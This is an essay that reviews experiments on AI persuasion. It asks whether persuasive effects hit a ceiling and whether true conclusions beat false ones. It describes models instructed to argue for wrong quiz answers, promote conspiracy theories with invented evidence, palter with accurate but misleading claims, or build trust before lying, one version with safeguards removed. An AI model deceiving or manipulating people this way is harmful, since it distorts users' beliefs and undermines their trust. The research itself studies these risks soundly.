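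The result may not extend to deeply held beliefs. Few people care much about when to exercise, whereas someone defending her religion might argue back even if she believed her partner was an AI. The design Tomaino describes randomized what people believed about their partner but not how much they argued back, so the evidence that believing the partner was an AI increased persuasion is stronger than the evidence that it did so because people argued less. Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes.

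Even a mediocre chatbot would have this advantage, so it could make every AI more persuasive without helping better models more than worse ones. It also may not last, because many chatbots readily give way when a user contradicts them, and people who notice this may start arguing again.

### Attention outside experiments

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, doubts that persuasive AI will matter as much as some people fear. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and thinks it is harder to get someone's attention and hardest to change a view they already hold.

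Field evidence supports him on attention. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomized experiment during a real election with ads shown more than 1.1 million times. They measured the Democratic vote share in each precinct and estimated a small effect fairly precisely. Unlike a survey experiment, this kind of test includes voters who never saw the ads or ignored them.

Simon's other point, about views people already hold, fits the British experiments less well. People who initially disagreed moved further than the average participant. They had more room to move on the scale, and probably few had spent years defending a view on the policy they were assigned. Still, the result suggests that merely having an opinion is a weaker barrier than never hearing the argument.

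The cost of attention also limits how much campaigns can save by using AI. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the price of reaching people. A model writes almost for free, but the saving is only a quarter to a half because the campaign still has to pay to reach voters.

Being more persuasive would still help when attention is scarce. The cost of persuading one voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the share of people reached who change their minds. If reaching someone costs $3 and 5% change their minds, each persuaded voter costs $60. A model that persuaded 10% would cut this to $30. A higher cost of reaching people reduces the number a campaign can influence, but not the proportional benefit of better persuasion.

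A direct reply to Simon is that people now give chatbots a great deal of attention without being paid to. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) notes that people increasingly ask AI for medical and mental-health advice. These conversations are private, so an opponent can't rebut what the chatbot tells someone, and journalists can't expose it as they might a misleading political ad.

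In a column reported in Bulgarian by Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, Bloomberg's Parmy Olson puts ChatGPT's audience at about 900 million people a week. Most would-be persuaders can't use that audience, she explains, because they can't simply alter ChatGPT. A campaign could put a language model on its own website or in a messaging service, which she thinks would take a few weeks and about $50,000 of computing. But it would then have to get voters to talk to the model, and the researchers in the British experiments had to pay people to do that.

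Limited exposure is therefore a serious obstacle for a campaign but a much smaller one for a company that runs a popular assistant. Even so, the company wouldn't necessarily get the effects seen in experiments. Someone who asks about insomnia hasn't agreed to a nine-minute debate about the pension age, and an assistant that kept changing the subject would soon lose users. Slightly slanting thousands of ordinary answers seems more practical, but a debate experiment can't measure how strong the effect would be.

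If attention is the main obstacle, AI could become steadily more persuasive in paid experiments while elections hardly changed. That would be good news about elections, but not evidence that human minds had reached a limit.

### What data would show a ceiling

None of the existing experiments isolates a limit in the listener, because each also had some other limit. The ads were short videos about famous candidates, the single messages had about 200 words, and the AI in the contest may have been limited by reading time. An effect that stayed flat across increasingly capable models would be evidence for a ceiling if the scale, format and reading time were not limiting it.

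An experiment could test for a human ceiling by using five or six generations of models and issues on which most people start well below the middle of the attitude scale. The models could choose between text, speech and pictures. Some participants would talk with the AI for 15 minutes, while others would have several sessions and could continue until they had nothing left to ask. If every model were more persuasive with the extra time, 15 minutes would be too short to reveal a ceiling. In that case, evidence for a ceiling would be that persuasion in the longest conversations levelled off at the same point for weak and strong models.

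The experiment would have to be large, because a modest gain could go undetected in a small one. If opinions varied as much as they did in the contest with experts, and 5,000 people talked with each model, the difference between the oldest and newest models would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. If the oldest moved people 13.0 points and the newest 13.3, the researchers could rule out a gain of more than about one point.

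Researchers would also need independent evidence that the newer models were better at arguing. Success at programming doesn't guarantee that, and a developer may have trained its latest model to avoid pushing opinions. Expert judges could compare the arguments without knowing which model wrote them. Giving every model the same training in persuasion would remove another possible reason for newer models being no more persuasive than older ones.

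The case for a human ceiling would be stronger still if different methods had the same maximum effect. If facts, stories and moral appeals each moved an audience by 20 points, and all three together also moved it by 20, the limit would probably lie in the listeners. The British experiments had not reached such a limit, since the estimated effect of their best combination of methods was well above the average.

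The researchers should then repeat the test with audiences that have different amounts to lose. On rent control, for example, the effect might level off at 10 points among landlords and 25 among tenants. If it leveled off at those same values for every model, the simplest explanation would be that the listeners set the limit.

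## Whether true conclusions persuade better than false ones when an AI argues

Most of the policy questions in the experiments described so far have no agreed right answer, so those experiments can't show whether being right helps a persuader. The best evidence comes from studies of quiz questions and conspiracy theories, where researchers had the same persuader argue for both true and false conclusions.

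### A quiz with good and bad advice

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. Each question had two possible answers and concerned trivia, illusions or forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone, while others discussed each question by text with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer on each question. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz-taker chose the answer they were arguing for. Quiz-takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

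A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company, as the persuader and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The table shows the share of correct answers. The last column is the gain from good advice minus the loss from bad advice, so a negative number means the persuader had more influence when it was wrong.

| Persuader | Quiz taken alone | Persuader argued for right answer | Persuader argued for wrong answer | Truth advantage |
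|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) | 0.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) | −2.9 points |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) | −9.2 points |

Judging from the published spreads, each truth advantage has a margin of error of about 7 points. The results for humans and Claude are therefore compatible with no advantage either way. DeepSeek seems to have been more persuasive when it argued for false conclusions.

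The comparison is biased against true conclusions, however, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. When 70% of people already know the answer, good advice can raise accuracy by at most 30 percentage points, but bad advice can lower it by up to 70. Comparing odds reduces this problem. Claude multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.0 when it was right and divided them by 1.9 when it was wrong. For humans, the factors were 1.5 and 1.4. By this measure, Claude and humans were each almost as persuasive when wrong as when right. DeepSeek was still more persuasive when wrong, with a factor of 2.2 compared with 1.7 when right.

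Liu and colleagues also report how often quiz-takers chose the answer their partner argued for. They followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Most of each gap, 43 points for Claude and 50 for humans, comes from what people already knew, so the gaps overstate how much more persuasive true answers are than false ones.

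Subtracting how often people gave the same answers on their own leaves a truth advantage of 2.5 percentage points for Claude and 9.4 for human persuaders. Following a truthful persuader means answering correctly, so the two rates should match, but people followed a truthful Claude 88.6% of the time and the table shows only 82.4% correct answers. It is unclear why. The truth advantage for Claude is close to zero on both sets of figures, but for human persuaders it could be anywhere from zero to 9 points.

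Part of Claude's influence came from a style that works equally well for right and wrong answers. It wrote about 70 words per question, while human persuaders wrote 14. It also used more absolute words, such as "completely" and "definitely", which statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its nearly 8-point lead over humans. That analysis is exploratory, and the effect may come from some other feature of Claude's writing that accompanied those words.

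### How bad advice lost its force

Claude and DeepSeek both lost influence during the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence stayed level. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed a human, but this lead shrank by about one point with each further question. DeepSeek's lead started at 7 points and shrank by about 0.8 points per question.

Most of the decline came from bad advice. With each question, people became 1.58 percentage points less likely to follow Claude's bad advice, but only 0.45 points less likely to follow its good advice, a decline too small to distinguish from zero. If the decline was linear, people would have followed Claude's bad advice about 53% of the time on the first question and 39% on the tenth. The pattern was similar for DeepSeek.

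So true conclusions may come to persuade better than false ones as people find out their adviser is unreliable. Liu and colleagues looked at cases in which quiz-takers remained at least 80% confident of the right answer after Claude argued for the wrong one. People followed Claude 72.6% of the time before such an experience and 60.5% of the time afterwards. Resisting a human persuader's bad advice made no significant difference to how often people followed that person later.

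The researchers didn't randomly assign these experiences, so other explanations are possible. People may also have tired of Claude's style, which a later Claude model rated as more repetitive than the humans'.

This protection has limits. The experiment forced each persuader to argue for wrong answers about half the time, including on questions where the quiz-taker knew the right answer. A deceiver who could choose would tell the truth about anything the listener could check and lie about the rest. Distrust also made people follow Claude less often overall, so they probably rejected some good advice.

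### Promoting and refuting conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) gave the first strong evidence that AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories. In the study, 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in it fell by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

Costello and colleagues have since shown that the reduction doesn't come merely from asking people twice. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 14.6 points after GPT-5.2 argued against the theory and by 1.4 points after it chatted about something else. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%).

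But these experiments tested only arguments against the theories. The same model might have strengthened people's beliefs just as much if the researchers had asked it to.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. A model then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. Unlike in the quiz, participants started near the middle, which left roughly equal room for movement in both directions. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

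In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for either side. The table shows how far belief moved in the intended direction for five of the models, and the share of claims that were false when the model promoted a theory.

| Model | Promotion | Refutation | Truth advantage | False claims in promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 | 26.5% |
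| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | +9.2 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 | 82.1% |

Neither version of GPT-4o showed a significant difference between promotion and refutation, and the intervals make a truth advantage of more than about 4 points unlikely. The newer models varied more. Claude was better at promoting the theories and Gemini at refuting them, but the average advantage across the three newer models was only 0.2 points. Part of Gemini's result arose because it tried to promote the theory in 88% of conversations when instructed to, compared with 97% for Claude.

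Inventing more evidence didn't reliably make a model more persuasive. Of the three newer models, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and promoted the theories most effectively. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the earlier evidence that false claims are largely a by-product of making many claims.

Participants didn't seem to notice when the AI was misleading them, much as in the contest with experts. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than the refuting AI's, and considered the two about equally unbiased. This comparison somewhat favours promotion, because people had chosen theories they found partly convincing and may have disliked hearing them contradicted. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether the AI was promoting or refuting a theory.

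### Large changes and corrections

Refutation produced more large changes in belief than promotion did, which the averages don't show. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model refuted the theory, compared with 7% when it promoted it. Promotion made up for this with more small changes. Many people came to find the theory somewhat more plausible after promotion, while a smaller group gave it up almost completely after refutation. Costello and colleagues also found more large changes from refutation with the newer models.

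The scale may explain some of this difference. The average starting rating was 55, which leaves slightly more room to fall than to rise. Someone who starts above 60 can't rise by 40 points, and someone who starts below 40 can't fall by that much, so the results depend on how many people started in each group. Comparing only people who started near 50 would show how much of the difference remains.

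Corrections also worked. After GPT-4o promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a new instance of the model rebutted the earlier false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below where it started.

This shows that the harm is reversible under very good conditions. The correcting model had the full transcript, and participants had just confirmed that they had probably seen false claims. Few people misled by a chatbot at home would get such help, and nobody tested whether a correction works after a month. The experiments also never reversed the order by having people hear a refutation first and then an AI arguing for the theory, so we can't tell whether true conclusions are harder to undo or people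 are mostly persuaded by whoever spoke last.

### How an accuracy instruction helps the truth

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues gave the standard GPT-4o the same two tasks but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of refutation stayed about the same, at 11.0 points, but the effect of promotion fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Truth therefore had an advantage of 6.4 points, up from almost none.

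The instruction limited which claims the model could use but didn't make people better at detecting falsehood. When models can invent evidence, both sides can use whatever claims would help most, and listeners barely notice which are false. Requiring accuracy weakens the refuting side very little, because only 4.5% of its claims were false to begin with. It weakens the promoting side much more, because 22.8% of its claims had been false, and a model can tailor an invented claim to fit its argument exactly. With accuracy required, even a listener who believes every plausible claim tends to end up closer to the truth.

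Some of the change came from the model abandoning its task. In 14.8% of the conversations where it should have promoted the theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it began setting out accurate facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. For the average across all conversations to be 4.55, belief must have risen in the others by about

(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 = 7.8 points

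About 3 points of the roughly 7-point drop in promotion came from the model abandoning its task, and about 4 came from weaker arguments when it did as instructed. The 4 points are better evidence of a truth advantage because the model was still trying to persuade. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the model would have argued for either side, promotion was 3.1 points less effective than refutation, with an interval from 0.1 to 6.1.

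These figures are less certain than the contrast between 11.9 and 4.6 suggests. The researchers recruited separately for each experiment, and the average age was 59 in the second and 48 in the third. The analysis was also exploratory. But refutation had similar effects in both groups, so the result probably isn't because one group changed their minds more easily in general.

An argument can mislead even when each of its claims is accurate. For example, a chatbot can accurately say that the US government has secretly experimented on its own citizens to suggest that aircraft are now spraying them with chemicals. Researchers call this "paltering". When the model was told to be accurate, only 5.9% of claims in the conversations promoting conspiracy theories were false, but it still made people believe the theories more.

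Developers can build in a similar constraint. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 had the same permission to invent evidence as Claude, Gemini and Grok. But when instructed to promote the theory, it tried to do so in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average.

That is good for users, but it isn't a truth advantage as defined here, because the model made little effort to argue the false side. The benefit also depends on who builds and instructs the model, since someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can leave out the accuracy instruction and choose a model that complies.

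### What people would post

Refutation had its clearest advantage in what people were willing to share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After refutation, the proportion who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2.

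Promotion changed posting much less. Claude increased the share who would post in favour by 8.8 percentage points and Grok by 8.5, but neither increase was quite statistically significant. Gemini's increase of about 4 points was further from significance. When Costello and colleagues counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, refutation shifted posting about three times as much as promotion did. The paper's ratio of 28 to 1 includes conversations in which GPT-5.2 undermined the theory it was meant to promote.

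Differences in belief don't explain this gap, since Claude and Grok changed beliefs at least as much through promotion as through refutation. The gap appeared even among people whose beliefs hadn't moved in the AI's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about sharing claims that might be false, partly because doing so could damage their reputation.

That explanation is plausible, but such caution might favor respectable opinions more than true ones. People may hesitate to post about conspiracies for fear of seeming odd, whether or not the theory is true. A test could use false claims that carry no stigma, such as a wrong date for a famous battle. If people were as willing to share the wrong date as the correct one, caution about looking foolish would be the better explanation. The posts were also imaginary, so the experiment measured intentions rather than actual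 sharing.

### Refuting theories about recent events

Debunkers have had decades to collect evidence about the Moon landings. If refutations work mainly because the truth has better evidence behind it, they should work less well when little evidence exists.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this within days of two attacks. They recruited people with conspiratorial beliefs about each attack: 472 for the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 for the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Google's Gemini argued against each person's theory. Compared with an unrelated chat, this reduced belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment.

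These effects are a little over half the size of the roughly 13-point difference that *Just the Facts* found relative to an unrelated chat, so refutation seems to weaken when evidence is scarce. But the experiments used different models and different rules for who counted as a believer, which could explain part of the gap.

Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so Gemini relied less on evidence and reasoning than GPT-4 had with older theories. It more often stressed how much was unknown, asked people what would change their minds and urged them to consult credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and Gemini argued about that case much as GPT-4 had about the older theories. Even when refuting theories, Gemini sometimes got basic facts wrong, and in 34 of the conversations about Kirk it claimed that he hadn't been murdered.

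Another group read a list of 15 sourced facts about the event. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* gives Cornell University's estimate that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective as this list at reducing people's belief in their own theory. The ratio is unstable because the list reduced belief by only about a point more than the unrelated chat did. The differences of 5.6 and 6.5 points between the chatbot and the list are more informative, and they suggest that facts do little if nobody connects them to a person's reasons for believing the theory.

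Some of the effect may also have carried over to later events. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked with the refuting chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But in the Kirk study, the conversation made no significant difference to beliefs about a later mass shooting at a church.

No AI argued for these theories, so the experiments can't show whether true conclusions persuade better than false ones. It is also unclear how much the truth contributed to the results, since Gemini could reduce belief without establishing what had happened. Urging people to wait for evidence is sensible after a confusing event, but it could also make them doubt a real conspiracy before the proof came out. Costello and colleagues hope that attempts to refute a real conspiracy would fail, at least once evidence of it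 was available, but they haven't tested this.

### AI debaters and their own beliefs

Some researchers have proposed using debates between AI systems to help people supervise models more capable than themselves. This would work best if a false position were harder to defend than to refute. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) examines the related question of whether a model argues better for a position it holds.

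They first asked four models for their opinions on moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity. To identify stable opinions, they repeated and rephrased the questions and kept the 145 on which all the models were consistent. The models then debated each other, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. All four did better when they argued for the position they had said they held.

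The finding concerns what the model believes rather than what is true, because these questions have no agreed answers. A model could gain the same advantage when arguing for a false claim it believed. The advantage would favor true conclusions only to the extent that the model's beliefs were accurate.

The judge's own opinions may also explain much of the result. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to choose the same side whichever model defended it, with average agreement between 78% and 86% depending on the format. Models trained on similar text are likely to share many opinions. If the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions, the debaters would win more often when arguing for what they believed, even if they argued no better.

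Another model, GPT-5, separately compared the arguments each debater had written for and against its own opinion, and rated those against it as clearer and more relevant. With human listeners, Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories more effectively than it refuted them, although it presumably didn't believe most of them. So there is little sign that disbelief makes an AI much less persuasive to people.

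### Which advantages a deceiver could avoid

True conclusions were not consistently more persuasive than false ones when the persuader could invent evidence and people answered immediately afterwards. This held for average belief in conspiracy theories and, as far as one can tell from the conflicting figures, for Claude's advice in the quiz.

Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate gave true conclusions an advantage over false ones in changing beliefs, but a determined deceiver can avoid this by using another model or a different instruction. The advantages that depend on listeners are harder to avoid. People followed an AI's bad advice less as the quiz went on. Very large changes in belief were more common when the AI refuted a conspiracy theory than when it promoted one, and promotion did little to increase the share of people who would post in favour of the theory. A deceiver could still get around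 some of these obstacles by lying only about things people can't check and choosing falsehoods that sound respectable.

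## Whether a ceiling would protect or erode truth's advantage

If people respond a little better to arguments for true conclusions than to arguments for false ones, a ceiling on persuasion might protect that advantage by limiting how persuasive a falsehood could become. But arguments for true conclusions might also reach the ceiling first, and better persuaders could then help arguments for false ones catch up.

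### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A persuader's skill, *s*, is the persuasive effect in percentage points that it would have for a false conclusion if there were no ceiling. True conclusions get a head start of *d* points. The ceilings are CT for true conclusions and CF for false ones. The persuader then achieves

true conclusion: min(*s* + *d*, CT)

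false conclusion: min(*s*, CF)

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The truth advantage is the first result minus the second. With a head start of 3 points, it works out as follows:

| Persuader's skill | Shared ceiling of 15 | Ceilings of 18 (true) and 15 (false) | Ceilings of 15 (true) and 10 (false) | Shared ceiling of 15, but no skill above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
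| 12 | 3 | 3 | 5 | – |
| 13 | 2 | 3 | 5 | – |
| 15 or more | 0 | 3 | 5 | – |

If people can be moved at most 15 points towards any conclusion, true or false, a persuader with a skill of 12 moves them 15 points towards a true conclusion and 12 towards a false one. At a skill of 13, the persuader still moves them 15 points towards the true conclusion, but now 13 towards the false one. At a skill of 15 or more, both shifts are 15 points. True conclusions reach the ceiling first because of their head start, and extra skill then helps only false ones until they reach it too.

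If the ceiling for true conclusions is 3 points higher than for false ones, true conclusions keep a 3-point lead however good persuaders become. If the ceiling is 10 for false conclusions and 15 for true ones, the lead grows to 5 points. In the last column, every persuader's skill is limited to 10 or below, so nobody gets near the shared ceiling and the lead stays at 3 points.

The truth advantage is *d* for weak persuaders, and for very strong ones it is the ceiling for true conclusions minus the ceiling for false ones (CT − CF). The ceilings therefore erode the advantage if CT is higher than CF by less than *d*, and reverse it if CF is higher. A reversal could happen if the side arguing for the false conclusion invents evidence while the other sticks to the facts, because the honest side eventually runs out of favourable facts. For example, if *d* is 3 points and the ceilings are 15 for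 true conclusions and 18 for false ones, truth's 3-point lead becomes a 3-point deficit once skill reaches 18.

In practice, persuasive effects would probably level off gradually rather than stop growing abruptly. Under a shared ceiling, truth's advantage would then start shrinking well before any persuader reached that ceiling.

### What each case requires

True and false claims would share a ceiling on persuasion only if people's resistance didn't depend on whether a claim is true. For example, a listener might refuse to move more than 15 points on a stranger's word, whatever the stranger says. Costello and colleagues argue that people can't check claims in the middle of a conversation, so invented facts can persuade just as real ones do.

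For truth to have a higher ceiling, there has to be more good evidence for it, so that someone arguing for a falsehood runs out sooner. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is optimistic about AI persuasion and points to how much it relies on facts and evidence. If AI persuades mainly with evidence, the side with more of it should have the higher ceiling.

But false conclusions often have plenty of accurate evidence too. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in their first three experiments. Having more evidence also helps only if there is time to present it, and both sides may have more than enough to fill a nine-minute chat.

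False conclusions can have a lower ceiling only if they meet resistance that skill can't overcome. Sometimes that resistance comes from logic. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had models argue for right and wrong answers to reasoning questions. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half as big as it is on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up 54% of the time.

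Few falsehoods are that hard to defend. On 11 of the 30 questions, no model ever gave up defending the falsehood. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, but the researchers had already removed the questions that caused the most trouble.

A ceiling would preserve truth's advantage if it limited what persuaders can say rather than how far listeners will move. For example, on a website that allows only 50 words per reply, a true argument could remain slightly more convincing than a false one of the same length. Either limit could make persuasive effects level off, but only a limit on listeners would let falsehoods catch up. So we can't use a plateau in an experiment to predict what will happen to truth's advantage unless we know what caused the plateau.

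### Which case the measured gaps fit

The most direct comparison of a stronger and a weaker persuader comes from the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues. People answered two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser, either GPT-5 or another participant. On the last question, the adviser always argued against the person's first answer, which was right about half the time. The table shows how often people switched.

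| Adviser | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |

GPT-5 did 13 points better than people when arguing for right answers and 30 points better when arguing for wrong ones. A shared ceiling would produce this pattern. Jones and colleagues suggest that truth's advantage may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive.

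But the evidence for that is weak. The experiment had only 263 of these final conversations, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance (P = 0.27). GPT-5 also had less room to improve with right answers, because the share of people who switch can't exceed 100%. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since GPT-5's odds of success were about 1.9 times the human persuaders' with right answers and 3.5 times with wrong ones.

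Part of the human gap came from the persuaders rather than the listeners. When people argued against their own first answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was right and 26% if it was wrong. When they argued for their own first answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. People seem to be bad at defending something they believe is false. GPT-5 may be better at it, which would partly explain why the gap shrank.

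The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues gives even weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Claude's lead over paid humans was 3.5 points when the advice was right and 10.3 points when it was wrong. Measured in odds, though, its advantage was similar in the two cases, about 1.4 times for right advice and 1.5 times for wrong advice, so there is little sign of a ceiling.

With conspiracy theories, truth had hardly any advantage to erode. On average, Claude, Gemini and Grok moved belief 7 or 8 points further than standard GPT-4o did, both when they promoted a theory and when they refuted it, so GPT-4o can't have been at a ceiling for either. The comparison is rough because the models took part in different experiments. A lower ceiling for falsehoods seems more likely in what people were willing to post, since promoting a theory had little effect on that even with models that changed beliefs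 a lot.

Truth's advantage also depends on what listeners already know. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with someone. Among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, the AI was only about 1 point more successful when it argued for the truth. Among those who were 90% confident, the advantage was about 17 points. Most of the difference arose because confident people who were right were much harder to persuade than unsure people, while confident people who were wrong were almost as easy to persuade as unsure people.

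This is a problem for anyone who asks an AI about an unfamiliar subject, because they have little knowledge to help them resist a false answer. Confidence isn't a reliable sign that someone is right, either. People were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

No published experiment with human listeners seems to have varied both the truth of a persuader's conclusion and, over a wide range, the persuader's skill. Jones and colleagues cite an earlier study that comes closer, in which Khan and colleagues (2024) found that truth's advantage was smaller for better persuaders when one adviser argued alone. A clearer test would have one model argue for true and false answers to the same questions at several levels of skill, perhaps set by having a reward model choose the best of 1, 4 or 16 draft replies. If truth's advantage shrank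 as the persuasive effect of arguing for true answers levelled off, that would be good evidence of a shared ceiling.

### When one side has a better persuader

In real disputes, one side often has more money or better technology. Suppose both sides share a ceiling of 15 points, and the false side has a skill of 12 while the true side has a skill of 5. The true side's 3-point head start raises its effect to 8 points. If a listener hears both sides and the effects subtract, she ends up 4 points closer to the false conclusion. Below the ceiling, the false side wins whenever its skill exceeds the true side's by more than the 3-point head start.

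Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, expect AI to shift persuasive power towards those with money, data and AI expertise. They also warn that banning companies from using some kinds of persuasive AI could shift power to governments and criminals. In the model, a ban that only honest campaigns obey lowers their skill but not their opponents'.

McKenna, in *Sophistry on steroids?*, is mainly concerned that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss moral and political issues. That could happen even if AI were no more persuasive than people in any one conversation, because a company could supply most of the arguments people hear.

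A shared ceiling would help the weaker side here. If the false side's skill rose to 30, it would lead by 22 points without a ceiling but by only 7 with one. Under the ceiling, the true side could draw level with a skill of 12, because its 3-point head start would take it to the maximum of 15. So a shared ceiling removes truth's lead when both sides are highly skilled, but it also limits how much a rich liar can gain.

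Giving both sides the same AI restores truth's lead only while that AI is some way below the ceiling. If both sides have a skill of 12, truth leads by 3. If both have 15 or more, they tie, and the number of people each side reaches matters more. If the false side talks to 60% of voters and the true side to the other 40%, average opinion moves 3 points towards the falsehood (0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 15).

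### Rebuttal and feedback

Subtracting one effect from the other assumes that neither side responds to the other. But a good rebuttal can weaken an opponent's case, for instance by showing that a study it cites never took place. If exposing fabrications lowered the ceiling for false conclusions from 15 points to 10, two highly skilled persuaders would no longer tie, and the side arguing for the truth would lead by 5 points.

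Some evidence supports this. After an AI had promoted a conspiracy theory, detailed corrections left people believing it less than they had at the start. Jones and colleagues report that truth's advantage was larger in Khan's study of structured debate, where two advisers argue against each other, than in their own study with a single adviser.

But the side defending a falsehood can also rebut. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* asks whether AIs that rationalize bad beliefs could outmatch AIs that provide good ones. Someone whose assistant has an answer to every objection might never find a rebuttal convincing. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that two AIs in a debate may be unable to catch each other's lies.

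An independent check on the answers is more reliable. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 gave some people four right answers in a row and others four wrong ones. On the fifth question, it argued against a correct answer they were confident in. Half the participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Earlier advice | Persuaded on the fifth question, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
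|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Always right | 67% | 38% |

Four wrong answers removed most of the AI's influence when people received feedback, but didn't measurably reduce it when they received none. Feedback also seems to have made the previously honest AI more dangerous, because people had good reason to trust it when it finally lied. Checking therefore protects people much better against an AI that lies regularly than against one that builds trust before lying.

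### Argument as an asymmetric weapon

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017), in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, defends logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that is more useful to people who are right. Violence, emotional rhetoric and slick documentaries are symmetric because they work equally well for anyone, so someone who relies on them can win only by luck. In the model, a symmetric method has a head start of zero.

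Alexander sets strict conditions for debate. Both people must want to be there, respect each other, stick to the subject and accept that they might be wrong, and there should be no audience keeping score. Even then, he expects progress to be slow, but he thinks a small advantage can build up over time because the errors of many trustworthy people tend to cancel out.

A chatbot meets more of these conditions than many human opponents do. It is polite, keeps to the subject and has no audience to impress. But a chatbot told to argue for one side isn't looking for the truth. True conclusions had almost no advantage when GPT-4o could lie, but they did have one when the researchers told it to be accurate. This fits Alexander's view that debate works only in good faith. Listeners can't see a chatbot's instructions, so it is hard for them to know whether it is arguing in good faith.

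AI could also stop truth's small advantages from adding up. When a thousand people each ask a different friend, many of the friends' mistakes cancel out. But if they all ask the same slightly biased model, it pushes them all in the same wrong direction, and having another thousand people ask it doesn't correct the error.

Argument can also favour the wrong side of a question, in which case *d* is negative. Some communities that eat bitter cassava remove its cyanide through a long preparation process, though the cooks may not know why each step matters. A clever sceptic could talk a cook into skipping a step, and she would have no good argument for keeping it.

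### Whether being convinced is still evidence

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper from the University of Cambridge, argues that persuasive AI would be a problem even for people whose beliefs happen to be true. It predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and argues that AI may not be reliably truthful because of technical problems in training it. One plausible problem is that developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards convincing answers whether or not they are correct.

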